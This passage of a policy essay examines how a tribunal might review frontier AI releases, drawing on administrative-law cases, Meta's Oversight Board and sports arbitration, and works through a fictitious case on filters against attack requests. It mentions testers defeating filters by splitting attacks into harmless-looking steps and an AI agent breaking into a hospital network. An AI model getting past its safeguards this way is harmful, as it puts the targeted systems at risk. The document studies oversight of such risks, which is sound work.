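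Suppose a fourth developer hosts its model but has rewritten the filters since the evaluator tested them. The developer will cite A, and the challenger will cite B. The board must go back to the reasons and ask whether the old test still shows how well the new filters work. If users later get past several independently tested filters within days, the board should revise the principle itself, perhaps by requiring a longer test or a smaller first release.

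### May an agency start with a case?

The developer in ruling B could complain that nobody had told it to get an outside test. The managers in SEC v. Chenery made a similar complaint. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped them, for the second time, from profiting from shares they had bought while reorganising their company. No law or rule had forbidden the purchases, and the managers argued that the commission could ban such purchases only through a general rule for the future.

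The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in Chenery II (1947). It accepted that an agency, unlike a court, can make rules for the future, and should fill the gaps in a statute that way as far as possible. But it reasoned that an agency may face a problem it could not have foreseen, have too little experience with a problem to settle on a rule, or find that the problem varies too much for a general rule. The Court concluded that the choice between cases and rules therefore lies "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". All three difficulties are common with frontier AI.

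As for surprise, the Court observed that any decision on a new question has some retroactive effect, whoever makes it. The agency must weigh that effect against the harm of allowing a result that defeats the statute's purpose.

Justice Robert Jackson dissented, joined by Felix Frankfurter, and called this a "power to decide without law". Outsiders who had bought the same shares at the same time and price could convert them into stock in the new company, but the managers could not. The commission had also declined to say that such purchases were always wrong, so managers elsewhere still didn't know what they could do. Jackson mocked the majority for deferring to the commission's accumulated experience of a problem it had never faced. Frankfurter (1946) had objected months earlier that courts refer to some general rule when they make exceptions, whereas the commission had decided the case without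 one.

Lawson and Postell (2024) think lawyers have read Chenery II, whose main opinion had the support of only four justices, far too broadly. They argue that the Constitution justifies a strong presumption against agencies making law through individual cases. In an earlier version of the article, Lawson and Postell (2023) contend that the decision contained limits that have mostly disappeared from later law. The broad reading still prevails, and the Supreme Court relied on it in 1974. But the Court suggested then that a case might be the wrong way to set a new standard if doing so led to fines, or to liability for people who had relied on the agency's earlier statements.

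Due process also limits when an agency can apply a new principle to past conduct. In 2012 the US Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against the broadcasters Fox and ABC because the Federal Communications Commission had announced only after the broadcasts that a single expletive or a moment of nudity could break its rules.

A review board could avoid most of the unfairness by applying a new principle only to what developers do next. If it first required outside tests in March, it could order them for a model released in January, but it should not fine the developer for the two months without them. It could answer part of Jackson's objection by stating the principle in its ruling and explaining any later departure from it.

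### When every part of a decision affects the others

Suppose a developer wants to give 50 hospitals and banks access to a model that finds software flaws. Intelligence officials fear that a foreign government will reach the model through one of them. A rival with a similar product expects to lose customers, and excluded hospitals want to know why they must remain exposed.

The Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought courts were bad at problems of this kind, which he called polycentric. His essay "The Forms and Limits of Adjudication", circulated in draft from 1957 and published posthumously in 1978, includes the example of a collector who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether one museum should get a particular Renoir depends on which other paintings it gets, so each choice affects all the others. Fuller compared such a problem to a spider's web, in which pulling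 one strand changes the tension throughout.

Fuller argued that a court hearing is fair because those affected can present evidence and arguments to the person who decides. In a polycentric dispute, the judge can't hear everyone affected or foresee all the effects. Judges who try anyway may issue an order that fails, consult people informally outside the hearing, or redefine the problem as something simpler. Fuller preferred to leave such disputes to managers or negotiation.

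The release to the 50 organisations shows why. If the judge removes ten hospitals to satisfy the intelligence officials, criminals may concentrate on those ten. The rival may then rush to sell those hospitals its own model with weaker safeguards, which could create a greater security risk than the one the judge tried to reduce. But Fuller conceded that almost every dispute is polycentric to some degree. A judge could still decide whether the developer had done the tests it promised, since the answer doesn't depend on who gets the model.

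Abram Chayes described in 1976 how American judges were already managing such disputes. In his account, a traditional lawsuit has two sides and concerns a completed event. In the newer suits, about segregated schools, prisons and mental hospitals, many groups took part, the parties negotiated much of the court's order, and the judge supervised how it was carried out for years. Chayes thought judges had advantages in this work, including independence from politics and the ability to tailor a solution to one institution.

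A judge following Chayes would bring the hospitals, the rival and the intelligence agencies into the case. The parties might agree to start with 50 organisations, inspect the access logs every week and add more organisations unless something went wrong. This answers part of Fuller's objection, but the rival would have an incentive to cause delay and might learn the developer's secrets. Supervision can also last for decades. A suit over conditions in Alabama's mental hospitals, in which the judge set standards as detailed as one toilet for every eight patients, began in 1970 and ended in 2003.

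In his 1999 book *One Case at a Time*, Cass Sunstein argued that judges should often rule narrowly, on the facts before them, and avoid deep theories on which people disagree. A narrow ruling does less damage if it is wrong and leaves more to elected politicians. He thought this approach was especially useful when technology is changing fast. He also accepted that broad rules are better when people need to plan, because a narrow ruling leaves later judges to decide the remaining questions and everyone else to guess what they will decide.

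In the example, a narrow ruling would let the 50 organisations use the model for 60 days with the current safeguards and leave a general release undecided. That is probably the best first step, because the board would learn how the model behaves in use before deciding anything larger. The ruling would still affect the rival, however, and the next developer would learn little from it. A narrow ruling would also not help much if the developer wants to publish the weights, since they couldn't be recalled after 60 days. Fuller's warning matters most for later decisions. A board can judge whether a release is safe enough, but if a scarce defensive tool has to be rationed among hospitals, a legislature should decide how.

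### One rule for nuclear waste

Other questions recur in nearly the same form, so a single rule can answer them for all cases. The American litigation over nuclear waste shows the benefits and drawbacks of such a rule.

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission began a hearing on an operating licence for the Vermont Yankee reactor in Vernon, Vermont. The Natural Resources Defense Council wanted the licensing board to consider the environmental effects of reprocessing the used fuel and disposing of the waste, but the board refused. Federal law required the commission to weigh environmental effects, though, and objectors could raise the same issue about any reactor, so in November 1972 the commission proposed to deal with the issue in a general rule.

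The US Atomic Energy Commission held a two-day hearing in February 1973, without cross-examination or any right to demand documents. Its main evidence on disposing of the most dangerous waste was a statement of about 20 pages by Frank Pittman, one of its own officials. In April 1974 it adopted a table of the environmental effects of supplying a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor with fuel for a year, including land use, water use and radioactive releases. Licensing boards had to add these figures to each reactor's other environmental effects, and objectors could no longer dispute them in individual cases.

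The environmental group sued, and in 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington set aside the parts of the rule on waste. Chief Judge Bazelon, who wanted courts to review procedure rather than science, found that nobody had properly tested Pittman's assurances. He suggested several ways to do so, such as limited cross-examination or a technical advisory committee.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in Vermont Yankee v. NRDC (1978). Congress had specified how agencies must make ordinary rules, mainly by giving notice, inviting comments and explaining the result. Agencies may add further procedures, but courts can almost never require them to. The Court reasoned that agencies would otherwise have to guess which procedures a judge would later prefer, and would protect themselves by holding something like a full trial every time. It sent the case back for the lower court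 to decide whether the evidence supported the rule.

By 1979 the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had revised the table to assume that no long-lived waste would escape once operators had sealed it underground. The commission admitted that this was uncertain, but thought the uncertainty too small to affect any one licence. The Washington court struck the rule down again, and in Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC (1983) the Supreme Court again unanimously disagreed. The Court noted that the commission had disclosed the uncertainty and that cautious figures elsewhere in the table helped offset it. It also told judges to be at their most deferential about predictions at the frontiers of science, and approved of settling a common question once, for efficiency and consistency.

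The rule saved licensing boards from hearing the same geologists for each reactor and perhaps reaching different answers. But people living near a reactor could no longer question anyone about the waste figures, because the rulemaking had allowed no cross-examination and the boards couldn't reopen the subject at the licensing hearing. Residents could still argue about how the listed releases would affect health, or ask for an exception by showing special circumstances.

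A mistake in a general rule also affects every case that depends on it. In 2012 the Washington court struck down a related rule because the commission had not considered what would happen if the country never built a permanent repository. The commission then stopped issuing final reactor licences for two years while it wrote a replacement. Vermont Yankee closed in 2014 and its used fuel stayed on the site, since there was still nowhere to take it.

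For frontier AI, such a rule works best for questions that barely depend on the model, such as whether users can strip the safeguards from published weights. It is poorly suited to judging how well a particular model hacks. Congress could also let objectors cross-examine witnesses, as Bazelon wanted, because Vermont Yankee limits only the procedures that judges may add.

### Meta's Oversight Board

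A company can also let outsiders develop principles case by case without involving a court or agency. Facebook, now Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2018 to review decisions about which posts stay on its platforms. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020 and had 21 members at the end of 2025.

According to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), users can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own process, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to review, then assesses whether Meta followed its policies, values and human rights commitments. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes in-depth standard decisions, summary decisions for cases in which Meta has already reversed its decision, and expedited decisions for emergencies. All three types are binding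 unless carrying them out could break the law.

The Oversight Board's decisions bind Meta only on the post or account in dispute. LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process* reports that in June 2026 the Board upheld Meta's permanent ban on an Instagram account used to threaten a journalist. The Board also found that Meta explains its penalties poorly and recommended a page where users could see their violations and appeals. Meta had to follow the ruling on the ban but could decline to build the page. It has 60 days to respond to a recommendation.

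Under the Board's charter, earlier decisions are highly persuasive when the facts and policies are substantially similar. The charter also calls for Meta to apply a ruling to identical posts in the same context where feasible. Repeated cases have sometimes led to a general rule. In several early decisions, the Board criticised Meta's policy on dangerous organisations for suppressing news and political discussion. In 2024 it issued a general opinion on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", which Meta was removing whenever it appeared near the name of someone designated under that policy. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta carried out most of this advice, after which the daily number of posts that used the word and reached more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The increase shows that the change had an effect, but not how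 many of the extra posts Meta would have been wrong to remove.

A 2026 Oversight Board opinion comes closer to reviewing a deployment decision. Meta had asked the Board for advice on extending Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts, beyond the United States. Jahangir (2026) explains in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that the Board did not oppose the expansion but set criteria for delaying it or leaving a country out, such as armed conflict or an approaching election. An AI board could write similar criteria for releasing a model in stages.

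The Oversight Board says Meta has kept its promise to honour the binding rulings. Compliance with recommendations is harder to judge. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025. The Board says Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300. But the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gave 74% for "implementation or progress", a broader category, and in September 2026 its home page still gave 60% for recommendations "implemented or in progress". The home page may be out of date, but the 75% probably includes some unfinished work.

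An appendix to Meta's report for the second half of 2025 classifies 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and two as needing no further updates. Meta seems to have listed only the recommendations it was still tracking, so these numbers don't give an overall success rate. The Board asks Meta for proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented, a sensible precaution for an AI board to copy.

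### Independence and reach

In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) credits the Board with meaningful independence and real reforms, but argues that it gives thin reasons and avoids the hardest questions. In its best-known case, in 2021, the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but gave the company six months to choose a definite penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. Thin reasoning is a serious fault in a body that works through cases, because nobody can tell which facts mattered or predict the next decision. Douek adds that the Board tracks whether Meta adopts its advice but not whether users are better off as a result.

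Meta pays for the Board through a trust and can't take back money it has already committed. This protects members who rule against the company, but Meta can still decline to renew the funding. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* cites a report that the company had considered abandoning the Board in 2026. In May, Meta added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Its previous commitment was at least $30 million a year for three years. An AI board would be safer if it were funded by a legally required levy on all large developers, so that no single company could close it.

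The Board's reach is also limited. *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future* points out that the Board can't review Meta's ranking of posts, political advertising or decisions to comply with local law. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the Board could respond only afterwards. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board made 17 recommendations that April. An AI board with the same powers might rule on one user's blocked account while the developer released a new model to everybody.

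Meta's Oversight Board hears very few cases. It used to issue 12 to 16 decisions a year, and although the number has since grown, the Cato Institute's *New Report Analyzing Meta’s Oversight Board Finds Mixed Impact Advancing Free Expression* finds that the board corrects a tiny fraction of Meta's errors. The same study rates the board's record on creating broad norms as mixed. This is the more worrying criticism, because a body that hears so few cases can have a large effect only through the principles it sets.

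Another European body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about social media content in bulk, though under EU law its decisions don't bind the platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible. When the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so this figure doesn't measure the platforms' overall error rate. But thousands of outcomes can reveal a recurring fault that a few carefully chosen cases would not.

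### Choosing between a case and a rule

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to make and less to apply, so they are worth making when an issue comes up often. If a rule costs F to write, a case costs c without the rule and k with it, the rule pays for itself when the number of cases exceeds

F ÷ (c − k).

If we assume that making a rule costs $2 million, arguing a case from scratch costs $300,000 and arguing one under the rule costs $50,000, the rule breaks even after eight cases. That requires two cases a year if the rule stays useful for four years, but a rate of 16 a year if new models make it obsolete after six months.

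| Consideration | Favours cases | Favours a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The issue has come up once or twice | It comes up with most releases |
| Similarity | The answer depends on the particular model | The answer is nearly the same for all models |
| Pace of change | The rule would be obsolete soon after its adoption | The underlying fact is stable |
| Need for notice | Developers can adapt cheaply after a ruling | They must plan months ahead, or could face fines |
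| Quality of facts | The parties can test detailed evidence about one model | Reliable evidence covers many models and developers |

Developers need plenty of notice about how much testing a new model requires, but the right tests change quickly. A rule could therefore require an independent test without naming one, while the board keeps a list of accepted tests that it can update every few months.

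Cases can also give a misleading picture of the industry, because developers tend to settle the ones they expect to lose. A board that saw only contested cases might conclude that safeguards usually work. Before writing a rule, it should collect incident reports and test results from developers that have never appeared before it.

A rule can fail even if the facts behind it were correct. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the Institute for Law & AI describes a law Congress passed in 1992 to regulate home copying of digital music, on the assumption that people would use digital tape recorders. The law's definition left out recordings on computer hard drives, and a federal appeals court later held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player. An AI law that uses computing power as a proxy for danger could fail similarly if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing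 power. The institute recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text and reviewing the rule often.

### Precedents with an expiry date

A board could begin with narrow rulings and turn to rules when the same problem keeps recurring. For instance, if it made the same finding three times in 12 months, involving at least two developers, it would have 30 days to propose a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. The number three is arbitrary, but a fixed trigger prevents the board from putting off a difficult subject indefinitely. Developers could try to avoid the third finding by settling, so the count should include settlements in which the developer admits the fault. A single very serious incident should also start the 30-day period.

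The proposed rule would then go out for public comment, and affected users and smaller developers could point out consequences that the parties to the three cases had no reason to mention. The final rule should allow exceptions for a developer that can show its model differs in a way that matters.

Rulings about models go out of date quickly, but some parts last longer than others. In hypothetical ruling A, the board found that particular filters had survived an outside test. That finding should expire after a year, or sooner if the developer changes the filters, gives the model new tools or makes it clearly better at hacking. The principle in ruling B, that a developer shouldn't be the only one to test its filters, can last because it doesn't depend on any particular model. Ruling C depends on the fact that users can remove safeguards from published weights, so the board should reopen the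 question if engineers find a way to prevent this.

The board has to decide whether a model has changed enough that an earlier ruling no longer applies. The side that dislikes the ruling will claim it has, whether that is the developer or a challenger who opposed the release. That side should therefore have to show what changed and why it matters. Any conditions on the developer should stay in force until the board decides, because otherwise the developer could escape them with a minor update.

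Rulings that expire make planning harder, especially for a developer that starts a long training run under one ruling and finishes under another. The board could let the developer register its plan at the start and rely on the existing ruling for a fixed period, unless new evidence reveals a serious danger. Expired rulings would stay in the public archive, where later parties could still cite their reasoning.

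## A complete review worked from filing to decision

The following case is hypothetical. The developer, the tribunal, the law and the test results are all fictitious.

A developer notifies the tribunal that it will release a new model to the public in 30 days. The model is good at exploiting software flaws, so the developer has built filters to block requests for attacks. In its published safety framework, which the law makes binding, the developer promises that a persistent user will get a working attack in no more than 5% of attempts. An independent evaluator reports that the filters don't meet this limit. A public advocate, an official with the legal power to contest any major release, files a challenge. A hospital joins the case because an agent running on the developer's previous model broke into its network in the spring.

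The tribunal has one legal member and two technical members. Once a challenger makes a credible case, the developer must prove that its filters more likely than not meet the limit. In the tests below, an attempt succeeds if the user gets a program that takes over a simulated hospital network.

| Test | Version | Method | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's, as first reported | Planned release | One request, no follow-up | 4 of 200 (2%) | 0.5% to 5% |
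| Evaluator's | Three weeks older | Up to 40 messages | 13 of 100 (13%) | 7% to 21% |
| Neutral retest | Planned release | Up to 40 messages | 16 of 300 (5.3%) | 3% to 8.5% |

The developer's testers stopped as soon as the model refused. The evaluator's testers kept going, often by splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps, but the developer had since rewritten the filters they tested. The neutral retest therefore used the evaluator's method on the version the public would get.

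### The timetable

| Day | Step | If someone misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer gives notice and lodges its sealed record and a working copy of the model | The 30 days don't start |
| 3 | Evaluator reports; advocate and hospital file the challenge | A later challenge must rely on new information |
| 5 | Screening by the tribunal's chair, on paper | The challenge goes ahead |
| 8 | Developer answers; the advocate's experts open the record | The release date moves back a day for each day of delay |
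| 10 | Tribunal lists the gaps in the record | The developer gets the same two days to fill them |
| 12 | Developer fills the gaps; both sides agree on a plan for the retest | The tribunal may assume that missing data are unfavourable, and sets the plan itself |
| 13–18 | Neutral retest | The tribunal uses the runs completed so far |
| 21 | Joint expert session and hearing | The hearing goes ahead without the absent side |
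| 25 | Order with brief reasons | See day 30 |
| 28 | Full reasons | The order stands, but the time for an appeal doesn't start |
| 30 | Release, as far as the order allows | With no order, the developer may release the model without the disputed functions |
| 59 | Reassessment | The restriction lapses on day 120 unless the tribunal renews it |

If the advocate stops taking part, the tribunal still decides the case on the evaluator's report, because an official's lateness shouldn't deprive the public of protection. The default on day 30 is a compromise between releasing the whole model and keeping all of it off the market. The American AI Security Act would allow the full release if its own 30-day review ran late, while keeping the whole model off the market would punish the developer for the tribunal's delay.

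### The tribunal's reasoning

The advocate does not have to show injury, because the law gives it a right to challenge the decision. The chair rejects the advocate's general claim that the model is "unsafe" but accepts the claim about the filters, in which the advocate cites a limit, a test and a contrary result.

The developer says the challenge is premature because its engineers may improve the filters before launch. The tribunal disagrees because the developer has already chosen a version and a date, and can ask for a reassessment if it later makes the filters stricter.

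The one suspicious gap in the record is that the developer reported 200 runs, but its log numbers go up to 260. The developer says a crash spoiled the other 60, and the logs confirm this for 52 of them. The remaining eight were valid and one was a success, so the correct result is 5 successes in 208 runs, or 2.4%. The tribunal corrects the figure and finds no sign of dishonesty.

On the disputed fact, the tribunal relies on the neutral retest because the developer's test provides little evidence about persistent users and the evaluator tested filters that no longer exist. The tribunal finds a success rate of about 5.3%, but notes that the true rate could be above or below the limit. It also notes that the interval was calculated as if the 300 attempts were independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if the testers reused a few attack plans.

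Assuming every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the retest makes it about 66% likely that the true rate is above 5%, so the developer fails to prove that it meets the limit. If the advocate had borne the burden of proof instead, it would still have won under the ordinary standard but lost under a 75% standard. In a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported a halt, but the bill doesn't say how much evidence is adequate (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

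The advocate also argues that a criminal who tries ten times has a 42% chance of succeeding at least once. This is correct, but the chance would still be 40% if the success rate per attempt were exactly at the 5% limit. The argument is therefore an objection to the limit itself, which the tribunal has no power to change in this case. The tribunal publishes the calculation so that the legislature and the developer can reconsider the limit.

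The tribunal lets the release go ahead on day 30 but restricts the disputed functions. Only 40 vetted organisations may use the model to write or run attack code, which they need for testing their own defences. Other users get a stricter filter that refuses all such requests, including legitimate ones. A full suspension would have denied everyone the model's other functions, which nobody had challenged.

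### When the developer tries again

The developer may ask for the restriction to be lifted once it has changed the filters. The tribunal has to prevent it from simply repeating the test until it gets lucky. If the pass mark were 14 successes in 300, the highest number that makes a rate below 5% more likely than not, a filter with a true rate of 6% would pass about 20% of the time. Over five retests, its chance of passing at least once would be

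1 − (1 − 0.20)^5 ≈ 0.67.

The tribunal therefore allows at most eight successes in 300 on the repeat test. A 6% filter would pass less than 1% of the time, and a 2% filter about 85% of the time. But a 4% filter would usually fail, even though it meets the limit. The developer can ask for a longer test, which would distinguish 4% from 5% more reliably.

On day 45 the developer submits new filters, and the neutral tester finds five successes in 300 attempts. The tribunal finds no reports of misuse by the vetted organisations and lifts the restriction on day 59. The decision takes 14 days, the same time the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary to answer a developer's request to lift a halt.

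### Changing one fact

Without the hospital, the case would have run the same way until an appeal. If the tribunal had rejected the challenge, the advocate probably couldn't have taken it to a federal court. If there had been no tribunal and the advocate had started in federal court, the case would probably have ended at the screening stage.

If the developer had already published the weights, the tester should run the model without its filters, and the tribunal would replace the access limits with a warning to software companies and a ban on publishing a stronger version. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would also cover modified copies and later models trained substantially on the halted model's outputs. It would bind people who know of the order and act in concert with the developer, but apparently not someone who had already downloaded the model and was running it independently of the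 developer.

Classified evidence would change the record and the hearing. If an intelligence agency had seen foreign hackers use the evaluator's method, for example, the tribunal would need a special advocate for the excluded side. Its members and the neutral tester would need clearance before the case began, because getting it can take months. Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, has argued that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Even with a cleared team ready, classified evidence would probably add a week to the review, and the disputed functions would stay off during that time.

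A competitor's challenge would need more careful screening. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australian Takeovers Panel's new rule on standing* (2024) argues that Australia's panel is deliberately strict about who may apply, because companies used to sue each other as a tactic in takeover battles. An AI tribunal should probably be more lenient, since a competitor's engineers may be the outsiders best able to spot a fault, and 16 successes in 300 are equally strong evidence whoever complains. But only the competitor's outside lawyers and experts should see the record. The tribunal could also require the competitor to run the same test on its own model, which would discourage some tactical complaints.

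### Could a tribunal work this fast?

The Court of Arbitration for Sport is much faster. It has set up a temporary tribunal at every Olympics since 1996, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics*. Under its *Arbitration Rules applicable to the CAS ad hoc division*, a panel must decide within 24 hours of an application, though the division's president can extend the deadline in exceptional cases. The arbitrators must be at the Games and available at any time. They call a hearing at very short notice, usually by video or telephone, and the parties bring all their evidence and witnesses. The panel can announce the result first and give brief reasons later.

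Much of the preparation happens before any dispute. The Olympic Charter commits everyone taking part in the Games to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), as Ward Hadaway explain, so the parties rarely need to argue about where to sue. ArbitralWomen's *The CAS Ad Hoc Division* describes a staff including twelve arbitrators, court lawyers and three secretaries, with six more arbitrators for doping cases. At the 2026 Winter Games, doping cases again began in a separate division, under the court's *Arbitration Rules for the CAS Anti-Doping Division Milano Cortina 2026* (2025). An AI tribunal could similarly keep specialists on call for cyber, biological and loss-of-control cases.

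The disputes are also narrower. *A summary of CAS Ad Hoc decisions* (Ross, Lebbon and Alderuccio, 2024) sorts those from the Paris Games into jurisdiction, selection and qualification, field of play, and espionage. In the espionage case, football's governing body had deducted six points from Canada's women's team after a team staff member flew a drone over New Zealand's training. Nobody disputed the flight, so the arbitrators only had to decide about the penalty and didn't have to run an experiment. They dismissed the appeal four days after the deduction.

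Even these cases can get stuck on preliminary points. The Jamaican athlete Nayoka Clunis asked for a place in Paris after her federation left her off the entry list. Hall & Wilcox's *Paris 2024* reports that the International Olympic Committee argued that the panel lacked jurisdiction, partly because she had not named a specific decision and the dispute had arisen too early. Athletes must also normally use their sport's own appeals first. *The CAS Ad Hoc Division at the Olympic Games* notes an exception when those appeals would finish too late for the court to help. An AI tribunal could likewise require a complainant to ask the developer to fix the problem first, if enough time remained before the release.

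If a case needs a lot of evidence, the Olympic panel can issue a temporary order and send the dispute to the court's slower regular procedure. The hypothetical AI case would be an obvious candidate, because the deciding evidence didn't exist when the advocate filed.

The UK Takeover Panel, which supervises bids for companies, is a closer comparison because delay can decide whether a bid succeeds, much as it can decide whether a model still has a commercial lead. The Panel's staff, called the Executive, give rulings while a bid is under way. Under the Takeover Panel's *Hearings Committee Rules of Procedure* (2021), a company may get only a few hours to ask for a review, or up to a month, depending on the case. The chair, acting alone, can reject a hopeless request. Otherwise at least five committee members hear the whole dispute afresh, without formal rules of evidence, and the Executive's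 ruling normally stands in the meantime. If a party misses a deadline, the committee can draw inferences from the failure, exclude the party or dismiss its case.

The Panel can be informal because it has legal authority. The *Companies Act 2006* lets its rulings bind companies and allows its rules to include a power to stop conduct while it decides whether that conduct is lawful. The Takeover Panel's terms of reference (2025) let its Hearings Committee have the staff ask a court to enforce a ruling. The courts also give the Panel room to work. In the Datafin case (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Panel's decisions, but that it should normally let a bid continue and correct any legal error for the future. American courts have not adopted this approach for an AI tribunal, so a developer could ask a judge to suspend the order on day 26.

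Some Panel cases move quickly. In 2025 the chair of the Hearings Committee alone rejected a challenge concerning Third Point Investors, an investment company (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Takeover Panel Hearings Committee Chair Rejects Appeal Against Panel Executive Ruling*, 2025). The Takeover Panel's *Ruling of the Chairman of the Hearings Committee* (2025) is dated 1 September, and the Panel published it three days later, after the time for an appeal had expired. But a dispute over compensation for shareholders of MWB Group Holdings took much longer. The committee ruled in December 2023, and the Takeover Appeal Board decided the appeal more than seven months later (*In the matter of MWB Group Holdings plc*, 2024).

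Thirty days therefore looks achievable for a narrow question if the tribunal already has a working copy of the model, a suitable test and people ready to run it. It would be unrealistic for a new kind of danger that has no test yet. The hypothetical timetable also leaves less time for exchanging documents than the American FRONTIER Act would. When an evaluator warns that an earlier assessment no longer holds, the Act would give the developer seven days to respond and the evaluator another seven to comment, which is almost half of the thirty days.

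### Judging the tribunal's performance

The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to report to Congress at least twice a year on every emergency order and the outcome of each hearing. These reports would show who won each hearing, but Congress would need other measures to judge whether the decisions were good.

| Measure | What it should reveal | Misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from filing to decision | Whether rulings come before they are useless | The average falls because the tribunal rejects difficult cases or delays accepting them |
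| Share of cases dismissed before the merits | Whether screening removes weak complaints | A low share looks welcoming, but people with good complaints may have given up filing |
| Completeness of records | Whether developers lodge what the law requires | Every item is there, but the important test is missing because nobody ran it |
| Agreement between retests | Whether the measurements are reliable | Two testers agree because they used the same flawed attack plans |
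| Compliance with orders | Whether rulings change what developers do | Compliance is perfect because the orders ask for very little |
| Decisions later contradicted by incidents | Whether the tribunal approves dangerous models | A lucky year looks like good judgement |

Some disagreement between retests is normal. If two testers each make 300 attempts against a filter with a true failure rate of 5%, their results will differ by about 1.4 percentage points on average. A long series of near-identical results would suggest that the testers were copying each other. The tribunal should sometimes have a tester design new attacks without seeing the earlier ones.

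The incident count is the most important measure and probably the hardest to interpret. Suppose the tribunal approves 40 releases in a year, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious incident. The chance of a year without a serious incident is then 0.98^40, or about 45%. A careless tribunal whose approvals were twice as risky would still have about a 20% chance of such a year. Congress would therefore need to look at several years together, and at near misses.

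The result also depends on what counts as an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test. A tribunal using that definition might report no incidents after a similar attack.

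Incidents can also reveal that the tribunal was wrong to approve a model, but not that it was wrong to block one, because nobody sees how a blocked model would have behaved. A tribunal judged by incidents alone would therefore have a reason to block too many models. It can correct for this a little by tracking what happens when a comparable model is released in another country, or when vetted organisations use the functions it has withheld from everyone else.
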